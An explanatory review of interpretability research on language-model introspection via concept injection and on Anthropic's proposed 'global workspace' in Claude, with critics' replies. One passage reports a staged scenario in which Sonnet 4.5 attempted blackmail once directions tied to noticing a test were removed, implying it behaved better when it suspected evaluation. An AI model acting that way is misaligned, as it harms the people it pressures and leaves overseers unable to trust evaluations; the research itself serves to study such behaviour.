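Introspection is one of the things Olah said his team had found evidence of, and researchers have published criteria for it and run many tests. Asking a model about its inner life is not an adequate test, because language models learn from a great deal of human writing about inner lives and can imitate it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) set out four criteria and tested Anthropic's Claude models against them. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models, objected to it and narrowed its conclusion.

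### Four criteria

In Lindsey's definition, a model shows introspective awareness when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets all four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A description that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know something it doesn't know |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to say so |
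| Internality | The state affects the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written | A model sees that it keeps mentioning the sea and infers that something is pushing it to |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in this state, and the description comes from that representation | A push towards the word "love" completes the sentence "I am thinking about" |

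Lindsey acknowledges that the study does not directly demonstrate metacognitive representation. Lindsey looks for indirect evidence by asking the model questions whose answers the state alone can't produce. Pushing the model's state towards "love" can make the model say "love", but it doesn't obviously make the model say "yes" when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought.

A test also has to prevent the model from working out the answer from its input. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues gave models example sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations, then asked them to label new sentences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained probes on only the word vectors that enter the first layer. When the labels came from the main directions in which the activations varied, the probes predicted them at least as well as the models did. The models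 could therefore have succeeded by reading the sentences, without access to their own activations.

### The injection experiment

Lindsey's method, concept injection, avoids this problem by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. It is a form of steering, and works as follows:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activation just before it replies. Do the same for many other words. The concept vector v is the activation for "bread" minus the average for the other words.
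2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. While the model reads the question and replies, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, so that h becomes h + s × v, where s is the strength of the injection. On control trials, add nothing.
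5. Have another language model grade the reply. A success is a coherent reply that claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before it mentions the concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. They produced no false detections in 100 control trials. If their true false-detection rate were 3% or more, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be less than 5%.

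Lindsey chose the layer and strength based on their results, so the 20% success rate may be slightly too high. But Opus 4.1 also had some success at the same layer with new lists of words. It succeeded on some trials in every category and did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Most trials still failed. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean was calm.

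The results were much weaker when the prompt didn't explain the set-up. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, and the share of affirmative answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies to injections hinted at the concept. One of them, after an injection of "amphitheaters", described grand concert halls inside the model's processing.

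### Explanations other than introspection

A model could pass this test for less interesting reasons, and each calls for a different control.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The injection makes the model more likely to say yes to anything | Inject the same vectors and ask questions whose right answer is no |
| The injection pushes the model towards a word, and claiming to detect a thought is an excuse to use it | Let the model discuss the concept without claiming detection, or penalise it for naming one |
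| The model registers that something is unusual but not what it is | Check whether its wrong guesses resemble the injected concept |
| The model registers anything unusual, including odd text | Produce a similar disturbance with the prompt alone |

### A bias towards yes

Trials without an injection can't show whether the injection itself biases the model toward answering yes. Lindsey therefore injected the concept vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, and found no increase in yes answers.

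A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed the same check in *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025). After an adjustment for its usual preference for "no", the model appeared to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But those injections raised the logit for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the model was asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when it was asked a factual question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The two effects had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength, so a general bias toward "yes" explained all of the model's apparent success.

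Larger open models did better. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent replies, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9%, and Llama in at most 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rate could be several per cent.

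Injections had little effect on how these two models answered most ordinary factual questions, but Qwen sometimes affirmed false claims when questions were worded like the experiment. At one of the better settings, 29% of its replies claimed that it could feel hands, after a prompt saying that a researcher might have given it that sensation. For a similar prompt, 16.3% of its replies affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias toward answering yes explains only part of the effect at that setting.

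At many other layers, the injected models were just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that they had, although they had no evidence about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald discounted those layers. At the remaining layers, the models answered yes more often about themselves, which Lederman and Mahowald originally took as evidence that a model had direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this interpretation when they found that questions about the model itself also got few yes answers if the prompt was as long as the one about another model.

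Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, tested the bias in another way in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). If injections worked only by pushing the model along one direction that favours "yes", an injection in the opposite direction should favour "no". For each of 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B often detected, they injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors, once in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, both injections led the model to report an injection. A single direction can't explain that alone, though it may still contribute.

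### Asking where the injection was

Researchers can avoid yes-or-no questions by asking the model to locate an injection within a text. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences and injected a concept into the activations for one of them. At the best setting, the model picked the right sentence 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. These results show that the model was sensitive to injections even though it had failed the yes-or-no test, but both abilities disappeared when the injection came at later layers.

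Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, added "none" as an option and scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own reply as a clue. Three small models picked the right one of ten positions in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. They correctly chose "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. These were favourable cases, because the team kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a separate calibration. The team also found one or two attention heads in each model that helped select the answer. When they made these heads attend to a different position, the model most often reported that position. This is good evidence for grounding, because the answer depended on which position the heads attended to.

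However, finding the altered sentence may not be very hard. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 3 32B's answers with a linear probe's at several stages of training. The model read nine sentences, and the injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation.

| Stage of training | Probe finds the sentence | Model names the sentence |
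|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Before any training, the same kind of probe reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. This random-network control shows that even random layers carry a trace of the injection to the end of the prompt. Training taught the model to use such a trace in its answer, but a model could do this without any general ability to examine its own processing.

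### A push towards the injected word

Lindsey addressed the second rival explanation by telling Opus 4.1 that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it no longer needed to claim detection in order to mention the word. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues tested Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B with the same wording, and with a version that rewarded detection but penalised naming any concept. In both versions, the models still detected injections without false alarms. When the prompt did not explain the set-up, they detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms, much as Opus 4.1 had.

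In late 2025, Theia Vogel repeated Lindsey's experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Macar and colleagues report that Vogel found the size of the shift from "no" to "yes" depended largely on the prompt's framing. Lederman and Mahowald report that Vogel also found smaller models could deny detecting anything and still give "yes" a higher probability after an injection.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied the same model with a stricter design. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The model could use only what the injection had left in the stored activations, since the injection had ended and the model hadn't written any text under its influence.

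The probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3% with a plain question, but from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and quoted Lindsey's abstract. The team also used the logit lens, which converts the activations at intermediate layers into predictions of the next token. The signal was strongest a few layers before the end and then faded, so a model's activations can contain information that doesn't fully show in its answers.

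The document did not help every model. It reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The control results were also less clear than for Opus 4.1. Injections hardly affected questions with obvious answers, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, this increase was larger than the one for the question about injection. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model becoming less certain.

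### Detection without content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that two separate things happen when Opus 4.1 reports a thought about bread and seems to have recognised it. The model detects that something is unusual, then the injected vector pushes it towards the right word as it writes. If a model had some access to the content, its wrong guesses should be related to the injected concept. But 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Both models favoured common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected.

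Three further experiments point the same way:

- The researchers made the model appear to have said the concept word before the question. This increased correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by no more than 11.4.
- They stopped injecting before Qwen began its reply. It detected injections about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
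- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more sensitivity to content. After the injection stopped, they asked their model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine, and read its choice from a layer near the end. Under the best of 24 prompts, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, about as much as narrowing nine equally likely options down to three. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave the model biased towards a word, which would favour the right option even if the model recognised nothing. The test can't distinguish this bias from recognition.

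Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model uses the content of its internal states, without asking it about injections. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before the word appeared. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the word, did not have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the content of an earlier internal state. This does not contradict Lederman and Mahowald, who studied only reports of injections, but it means that the claim "models detect a disturbance without its content" does not hold for every kind of self-report.

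### Injection or altered input

In Lindsey's experiment, the claims "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a third kind of trial, in which they injected no concept and instead used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with one. Tests like this provide the discriminant evidence that construct validity requires.

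When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could give only Lindsey's two answers, they distinguished injections from normal trials, but they often reported an injection on the "obsessed" trials too. Those mistakes are hard to interpret because the models had no way to answer that the prompt was responsible. Singh and colleagues therefore also tested them with a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed near chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely passed the two-answer test and failed the three-answer test.

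A result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues supports this criticism. In some prompts, they falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept. The model did about as well with this description as with the correct one, so it apparently couldn't identify the kind of change they had made. Neither result settles the matter for Claude Opus 4.1, because researchers outside Anthropic could not alter its activations.

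Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly is not an alternative to introspection, because a report of an unusual internal state is introspective if it meets the other criteria. Their disagreement with Singh and colleagues is partly about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent the state as its own, and they point out that a very simple rule could produce accurate reports without doing so. The rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeded a certain length.

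### The circuit and the effect of training

Macar and colleagues found a mechanism in Gemma3-27B that is more complicated than such a rule. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Many earlier features, which respond to different injections, suppress the gates and so allow the model to say yes. When the researchers returned the leading gates to their normal values during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This supports the claim that the model has a mechanism for detecting anomalies, but it doesn't show that the features represent the model's own state.

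Models gained the ability to answer the yes-or-no question in later training. Before that training, Gemma answered yes in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been an injection. In OLMo-3.1-32B, accurate detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The base model in the study by Rubin and colleagues could already identify the altered sentence. A plausible reason is that a yes-or-no answer requires the model to judge how much disturbance is enough to answer yes, while choosing a sentence only requires comparing the sentences.

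Researchers can also train the ability directly. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to detect steering. Macar and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model detected steering 95.5% of the time, with no false positives, and named 71.2% of concepts it had not encountered in training. The model also became less reliable at refusing requests. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may install a mechanism for one task, in which case the results would be little evidence of what the model could do before.

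### What remains of the claim

| Form of the claim | Standing | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A model's answer can depend on a change in its activations that the text doesn't reveal | Survives in several models, though not in every test | Control questions that get as many yes answers, together with chance performance at locating injections |
| When a model reports an injection, it has recognised the concept | Narrowed to detecting a disturbance | Wrong guesses unrelated to the concept, as Lederman and Mahowald found |
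| The model can tell an injection from other unusual states | Unsupported in the open models tested | The same answers to injections and to prompts that cause a similar disturbance |
| The model represents its own state as such | Not shown | Reports that follow a simple cue even when the cue and the state come apart |

The surviving claim meets the criteria of grounding and internality, and on some trials accuracy. Researchers could test the claim about representing a state by following a proposal from Singh and colleagues. If the length of an activation vector seems to trigger the report, they could lengthen activations without injecting a concept, and inject a concept without changing the length. If the report followed the length each time, the model would be responding to length and not to the injection. Passing this test would be weaker evidence for the claim than failing would be against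 it, because the model might be responding to another cue. Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model uses the information, for instance by answering more cautiously.

Failed trials alone can't refute the claim that some models can sometimes introspect, because a defender can always say that a better prompt would have revealed the ability. Macar and colleagues offer evidence that models have more of this ability than they normally show. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. Hidden ability is therefore a reasonable explanation for some failures, but defenders could use it to explain every failure unless researchers fix the prompt, the injection settings and a failing score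 in advance.

All these experiments use disturbances that never occur in ordinary use. A model that detects an injected vector may still be unable to report why it gave a particular answer or whether it is uncertain. To test that, researchers would need a state that arises without an injection and that they can measure independently. They would then need to change the state without changing the text and see whether the model's description changed to match.

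## The dispute over a global workspace in Claude

People can report a thought, keep it in mind on purpose, reason with it and use it in tasks they have never tried before. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers announced that a small part of Claude's internal processing has all these uses. They called it a "global workspace", after a leading theory of consciousness. Neuroscientists, philosophers and other interpretability researchers disagree about how much of that description the experiments support.

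### The theory and two senses of "conscious"

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. In this theory, the brain is a collection of specialised processors for functions such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which holds little information at a time and broadcasts its contents to all the processors. The person can then talk about the information, reason with it and act on it.

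The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed a network of long-range neurons that could do this in the brain. They also described ignition, a sign that something has entered the workspace. About a quarter of a second after a person is shown a faint image, brain activity either jumps to a strong, widespread state or dies away. At the threshold of perception, the same image can have either effect.

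In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block separated two meanings of "conscious". Access consciousness means that information is available for reporting, reasoning and controlling action, whether or not anything is felt. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. Block worried that neuroscientists who relied on people's reports were measuring access and calling it experience. Some researchers reply that the two are the same thing, while Block thinks people can have experiences they can't report. Access concerns how a system processes information, so researchers can look for it in a neural network.

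### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first looked for activations that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They used a Jacobian, which is a table of rates of change. Suppose a layer's activation had only two numbers, and raising the first by 0.01 raised the final layer's first number by 0.02 and lowered its second by 0.01. The first column of the Jacobian would then be (2, −1). The second column would show how the final layer's numbers respond to changes in the earlier layer's second number.

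These rates depend on the text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a small push towards "spider" makes the model more likely to say "eight", but in most texts about spiders it doesn't. The team therefore averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts, and over each position t and every position t′ from t onwards:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Averaging is meant to remove effects that belong to one context and keep the general tendency to say "spider". To read an activation h at layer ℓ, the team calculates

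word scores = W · norm(J(ℓ) h),

where norm is a rescaling step and W is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into logits. The highest scores give a list of words. Leaving out J(ℓ) gives the logit lens, the older method that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used.

This "J-lens" assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions together may cover the whole activation space. The team's "J-space" is the set of activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can add up to, so it is not a separate compartment of the network. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations.

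For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word list from the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, the team swaps the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions. If the values are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", they change them to 0.5 and 3 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude then answers 6 instead of 8.

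### Five properties

Gurnee and colleagues tested for five properties that researchers associate with conscious access. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Property | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Asked the model to think of a sport, then swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" | The model said it had thought of rugby |
| Deliberate control | Told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting | "Orange" topped the word list in several layers |
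| Internal reasoning | Swapped the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials |
| Flexible use | Made the same swap in prompts asking for different facts | The matching answer came first in 76 of 192 trials |
| Selectivity | Swapped "Spanish" for "French" in tasks about a Spanish passage | Answers about the language changed, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish |

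The result on verbal report follows partly from the method. The team split its representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variation, and the remainder. When they swapped equally large amounts of each, swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. But the lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says, so the remainder was likely to have less effect. This resembles circular analysis, although the team measured the effect in new prompts.

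Selection explains less of the result on reasoning, because "ant" is not the answer to a question about legs. The direction for "ant" might still have contained some of the direction for "6". If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should start to work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". The animal swap started to work about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model computed the animal before the number.

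The experiment with 192 trials tested whether several processes can use the same representation. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each kind of item. In the best-known example, swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Across all the trials, the swap succeeded 40% of the time, or 53% (101 trials) at double strength. The new answer would rarely come first by accident, so this is good evidence that different processes can use one representation, but weak evidence that they usually do.

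Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present. The team suggests that swaps of number words may fail because Claude handles small numbers outside the workspace, or because the lens has the wrong directions for them. Any failed swap could be explained away by blaming the lens. However, the team can measure how strongly a word is present before a swap, so they could predict which new swaps will fail and then check.

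The Spanish experiment used eight passages that never named their language. After the swap, the model said the passage was in French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the language, and translated "hello" as "Bonjour". It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. "Spanish" was on the word list in every task, so a list can contain a word that the model isn't using for that task.

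This supports the idea that Claude has two ways of using the same fact. But the team made the swap only in the words of the question, so the model could have taken the language of its continuation directly from the unaltered passage. In a similar experiment on line length, they made the swap everywhere. Changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties changed the model's reported length from 46 to 65, but not where it broke the line. But the word list contained no numbers while the model was breaking lines, so the swap had little to change.

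The team also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Translation might seem as automatic as continuing a Spanish text, and the team admits that it can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. Unless someone can predict this, calling a task "flexible" risks meaning only that the ablation damages it.

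### What Anthropic does not claim

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on phenomenal consciousness, and they don't claim that Claude has everything global workspace theory describes. A transformer has no obviously separate processors, and within a single pass its signals don't loop back to earlier layers as they do in the brain. The lens finds only concepts with one-token names, and the team considers it an incomplete approximation of whatever workspace exists. They also don't claim that every dishonest plan must pass through the J-space, since a well-practised one might not.

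Anthropic's public summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds that it is unclear whether any experiment could determine if Claude has experiences. It also describes the J-space as what is on Claude's "mind" and calls its contents thoughts. Readers could easily infer more from these words than the disclaimers allow.

### Four claims and a replication

Anthropic invited three commentaries from outside researchers and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Nanda separates four claims that need different evidence. He also reports that he and two junior researchers tried to repeat the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

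**The scientific claim** is that models have a "cognitive space" where they store some intermediate results while processing a token. Nanda already suspected this and considers the evidence overwhelming. He was impressed by an experiment in which Claude completed a rhyming couplet. The planned rhyme, "fight", was on the word list before the model wrote the line, and swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". He also cites that while Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of its list in that order. A method that didn't use the lens found the same order.

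His results on Qwen were less consistent.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model what to think about | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step |
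| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Steps of a calculation | Failed |

Nanda says he replicated the core claims, but that seems generous, because the rhymes and the calculation were among the results he found most persuasive in Claude and neither appeared in Qwen. On two-step questions, swapping "France" may work in Qwen only because its direction resembles the one for "Paris", an explanation that Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out for Claude. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and that errors by his team or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures. The scientific claim is therefore well supported for the Claude models that Anthropic tested, but there is much less evidence for "language models" in general, which the paper's title refers to.

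**The methodological claim** is that both lenses can find this space, but the J-lens does so better. Nanda accepts this and attributes most of the improvement to including words the model might say later, as well as the next one. Ten prompts are almost as good as 1,000 for calculating the average, so the method takes little compute. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the paper, gives an example from a small open model, Gemma 3 4B. For a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

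However, scores for the lens can mislead. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes a version that appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different words ranked first across all the prompts, and all nine were generic filler. They came from a few dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are always unusually large. GPT-2 is far smaller than Claude and may have no workspace to find, so this failure is only weak evidence against the original result, but it shows that researchers need to read the lists of words as well as compare the scores.

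Nanda is only somewhat persuaded by the practical claim that the lens helps people audit models. When Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens's list of words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", although the model's reply never mentioned them. The lens suggested an explanation that Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of. He expects it to be good at producing hypotheses and worse at confirming them, and he would like to know how often it gives false alarms.

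An experiment on blackmail illustrates the difficulty. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a staged scenario. After the team removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. The share of runs in which it remarked that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that suspecting a test had helped keep the model honest. Nanda points out that removing the directions may only have stopped the model from writing those words, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards. He still thinks there is probably a real effect, because in more than a quarter of the original runs the model never mentioned a test, and it didn't attempt blackmail in those either.

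**The philosophical claim** is that the cognitive space is analogous to a global workspace. Nanda doesn't feel qualified to judge this and finds it the least interesting of the four claims. He writes that the theory seemed to make useful predictions, but that it is easy to read too much into an analysis done after the results are known.

### Whether it is a workspace

Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic, calling the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a version of their theory that researchers can take apart and test. Nobody designed Claude to have a workspace. If one emerged because it helps with flexible reasoning, brains and artificial networks may have arrived at the same solution. The swaps also let researchers replace the content of a thought and see what changes, which neuroscientists have long wanted to do in people.

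Their best evidence comes from experiments they proposed because they thought the first draft lacked proof of ignition. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a blend of two countries' word vectors. In early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

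The abrupt switch resembles ignition, but it could have other causes. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. A network that has to choose a next word must also settle on an interpretation at some point. The experiment needs a null model, such as a network that switches just as sharply but fails the tests of flexible use. If such networks are common, an abrupt switch is little evidence of a workspace.

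Another of their proposals, based on a test used with people, produced a less expected result. Claude read about a trip that included croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected how well Claude named France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to name another country. Global workspace theory links conscious access to overriding an automatic response, so it suggested an experiment that might have failed. A plainer description, such as "Claude stores intermediate results in a shared format", would not have led researchers to expect this result.

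Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between Claude and humans. The J-space seems to hold about 25 words at a time, whereas human working memory holds three or four items. Later experiments narrowed this gap by showing that many of the 25 words are aspects of one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once, and only one or two at any single layer. Claude's lack of loops is a larger difference, as is its lack of a body and of lasting memories of past conversations.

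The commentary by Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separates three versions of the claim.

| Version | What it requires | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | Some representations are available for report, reasoning and control | Strongly supported |
| Privileged stream | These representations also share mechanisms and influence one another | Some evidence, but not conclusive |
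| Workspace as in the theory | The stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them | Differs from what the paper found, which did not include such modules |

The first could be true without the second. For example, one group of representations might be available because it helps with arithmetic, and another because it helps with creative writing. Each could affect the model's words by its own route without affecting the other. The J-lens would find both groups, and a researcher could mistake them for a single workspace.

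Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence of a shared route. When they removed the 1% of attention heads that copied J-lens directions best, the model's rate of reporting injected concepts fell from 54% to 9%. Removing random heads from the same layers did not lower it. Butlin and colleagues reply that these heads were chosen for their average performance, so each might carry only fragments of the J-space. They also note that directions selected for being influential will naturally have wide influence.

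### From access to experience

Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced, but they remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. Scientists developed global workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people. That comparison would not reveal anything the two kinds of state share, such as living cells or a body to regulate, even if experience depended on it. A workspace might therefore be enough for experience in a brain but not in a computer.

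Dehaene and Naccache doubt that there is a separate question to answer. In their view, being conscious of something is having it enter the workspace, and the feeling that something is left over will fade as science explains more. If they are right, evidence of access is evidence of consciousness in the only sense there is. But this conclusion depends on their philosophical view, which the swaps don't test, because the results would have been the same if Block were right.

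When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-lens directions from some of the middle layers, Claude described its own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. Changes of the same size in other directions had little effect. Claude's descriptions of how a person feels while waiting for bad news also became flatter and more mechanical. The J-space therefore helps the model write about experience, whether that experience is attributed to Claude or to a person, and the result is not evidence that Claude's descriptions of itself are true.

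### Hoel's dilemma

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel attacked the paper in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, a post in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. His objection comes from *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), which he wrote with Johannes Kleiner and which appeared in a journal in 2021. It applies to theories of consciousness in general:

1. Researchers can't observe another system's experience, so they infer it from reports or other behaviour.
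2. A theory of consciousness predicts the experience from something else, usually the system's internal workings.
3. To test the theory, researchers compare the prediction with the inference. A mismatch counts against the theory.
4. If the prediction and the inference both come from the same source, they can never disagree, and no result could refute the theory.
5. If they come from independent sources, someone could substitute a system that gives the same reports but works differently inside. The inference would stay the same while the prediction changed, so the theory would be wrong about at least one of the systems.

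Step 5 concerns two systems that give identical reports, from which researchers infer the same experience, e. If the theory predicts p₁ for one system and p₂ for the other, and these differ, at least one of them must differ from e. The standard example is integrated information theory, the target of the 2023 letter. A network with loops can have a high Φ and give the same outputs as a network without loops, whose Φ is zero.

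Kleiner and Hoel conclude that most current theories of consciousness are either already false or impossible to test. They attribute this more to the field's reliance on reports than to any single theory.

Hoel thinks Anthropic's work has both problems. The J-lens measures how far an activation disposes the model to produce a word, so he regards the J-space as reportability averaged over many contexts. If a theory equated consciousness with this quantity and was tested against the model's reports, it would fall under step 4. He points out that even the logit lens, a more direct measure of output, captures much of the same structure. The theory might survive if the workspace occupies only the middle layers and excludes the last few, where the lens mostly shows the next word. But Gurnee and colleagues admit they drew this boundary in a "somewhat post-hoc" way.

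Hoel is right that the lens builds in a connection with report, but he goes too far in suggesting that the other properties come with it automatically. He asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning, and the paper itself contains one answer. The tuned lens, another method, learns to predict the model's output from its activations, and it tends to skip the unspoken steps and show the final answer. Directions that predict words well therefore needn't reveal how the model reached them. Removing the J-space also damaged some tasks more than others, which wasn't guaranteed in advance.

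### Replies to the dilemma

Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, argues that step 5 doesn't apply to many theories. Functionalist theories identify a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. Ganesh offers a proof that for a very broad class of them, no suitable substitute exists. If a theory's predictions depend on the same functions that produce the reports, the predictions can't change while the reports stay the same. This answers the charge that such theories are already false. But it makes step 4 more pressing, because the closer the predictions are to the reports, the less likely the two are to differ.

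*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) argues that a theory of consciousness can be falsified only relative to a fixed procedure for inferring experience. Without one, a defender whose prediction failed could decide that one of the two systems being compared was not reporting truthfully. This is Duhem's problem again, with the trustworthiness of reports as the auxiliary assumption. Anthropic's critics and supporters would both need to say beforehand which of Claude's statements, if any, count as evidence of experience.

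Neither reply is needed if the claim is only about access consciousness. Step 1 of the dilemma assumes that researchers are using reports to infer something they can't observe. But access is the availability of information for report, reasoning and control, so a report that follows a swap is itself an instance of access. Researchers can measure reasoning and control separately, and could find that a representation supports one but not another. Ordinary experiments could therefore disprove the claim that Claude has access to certain information.

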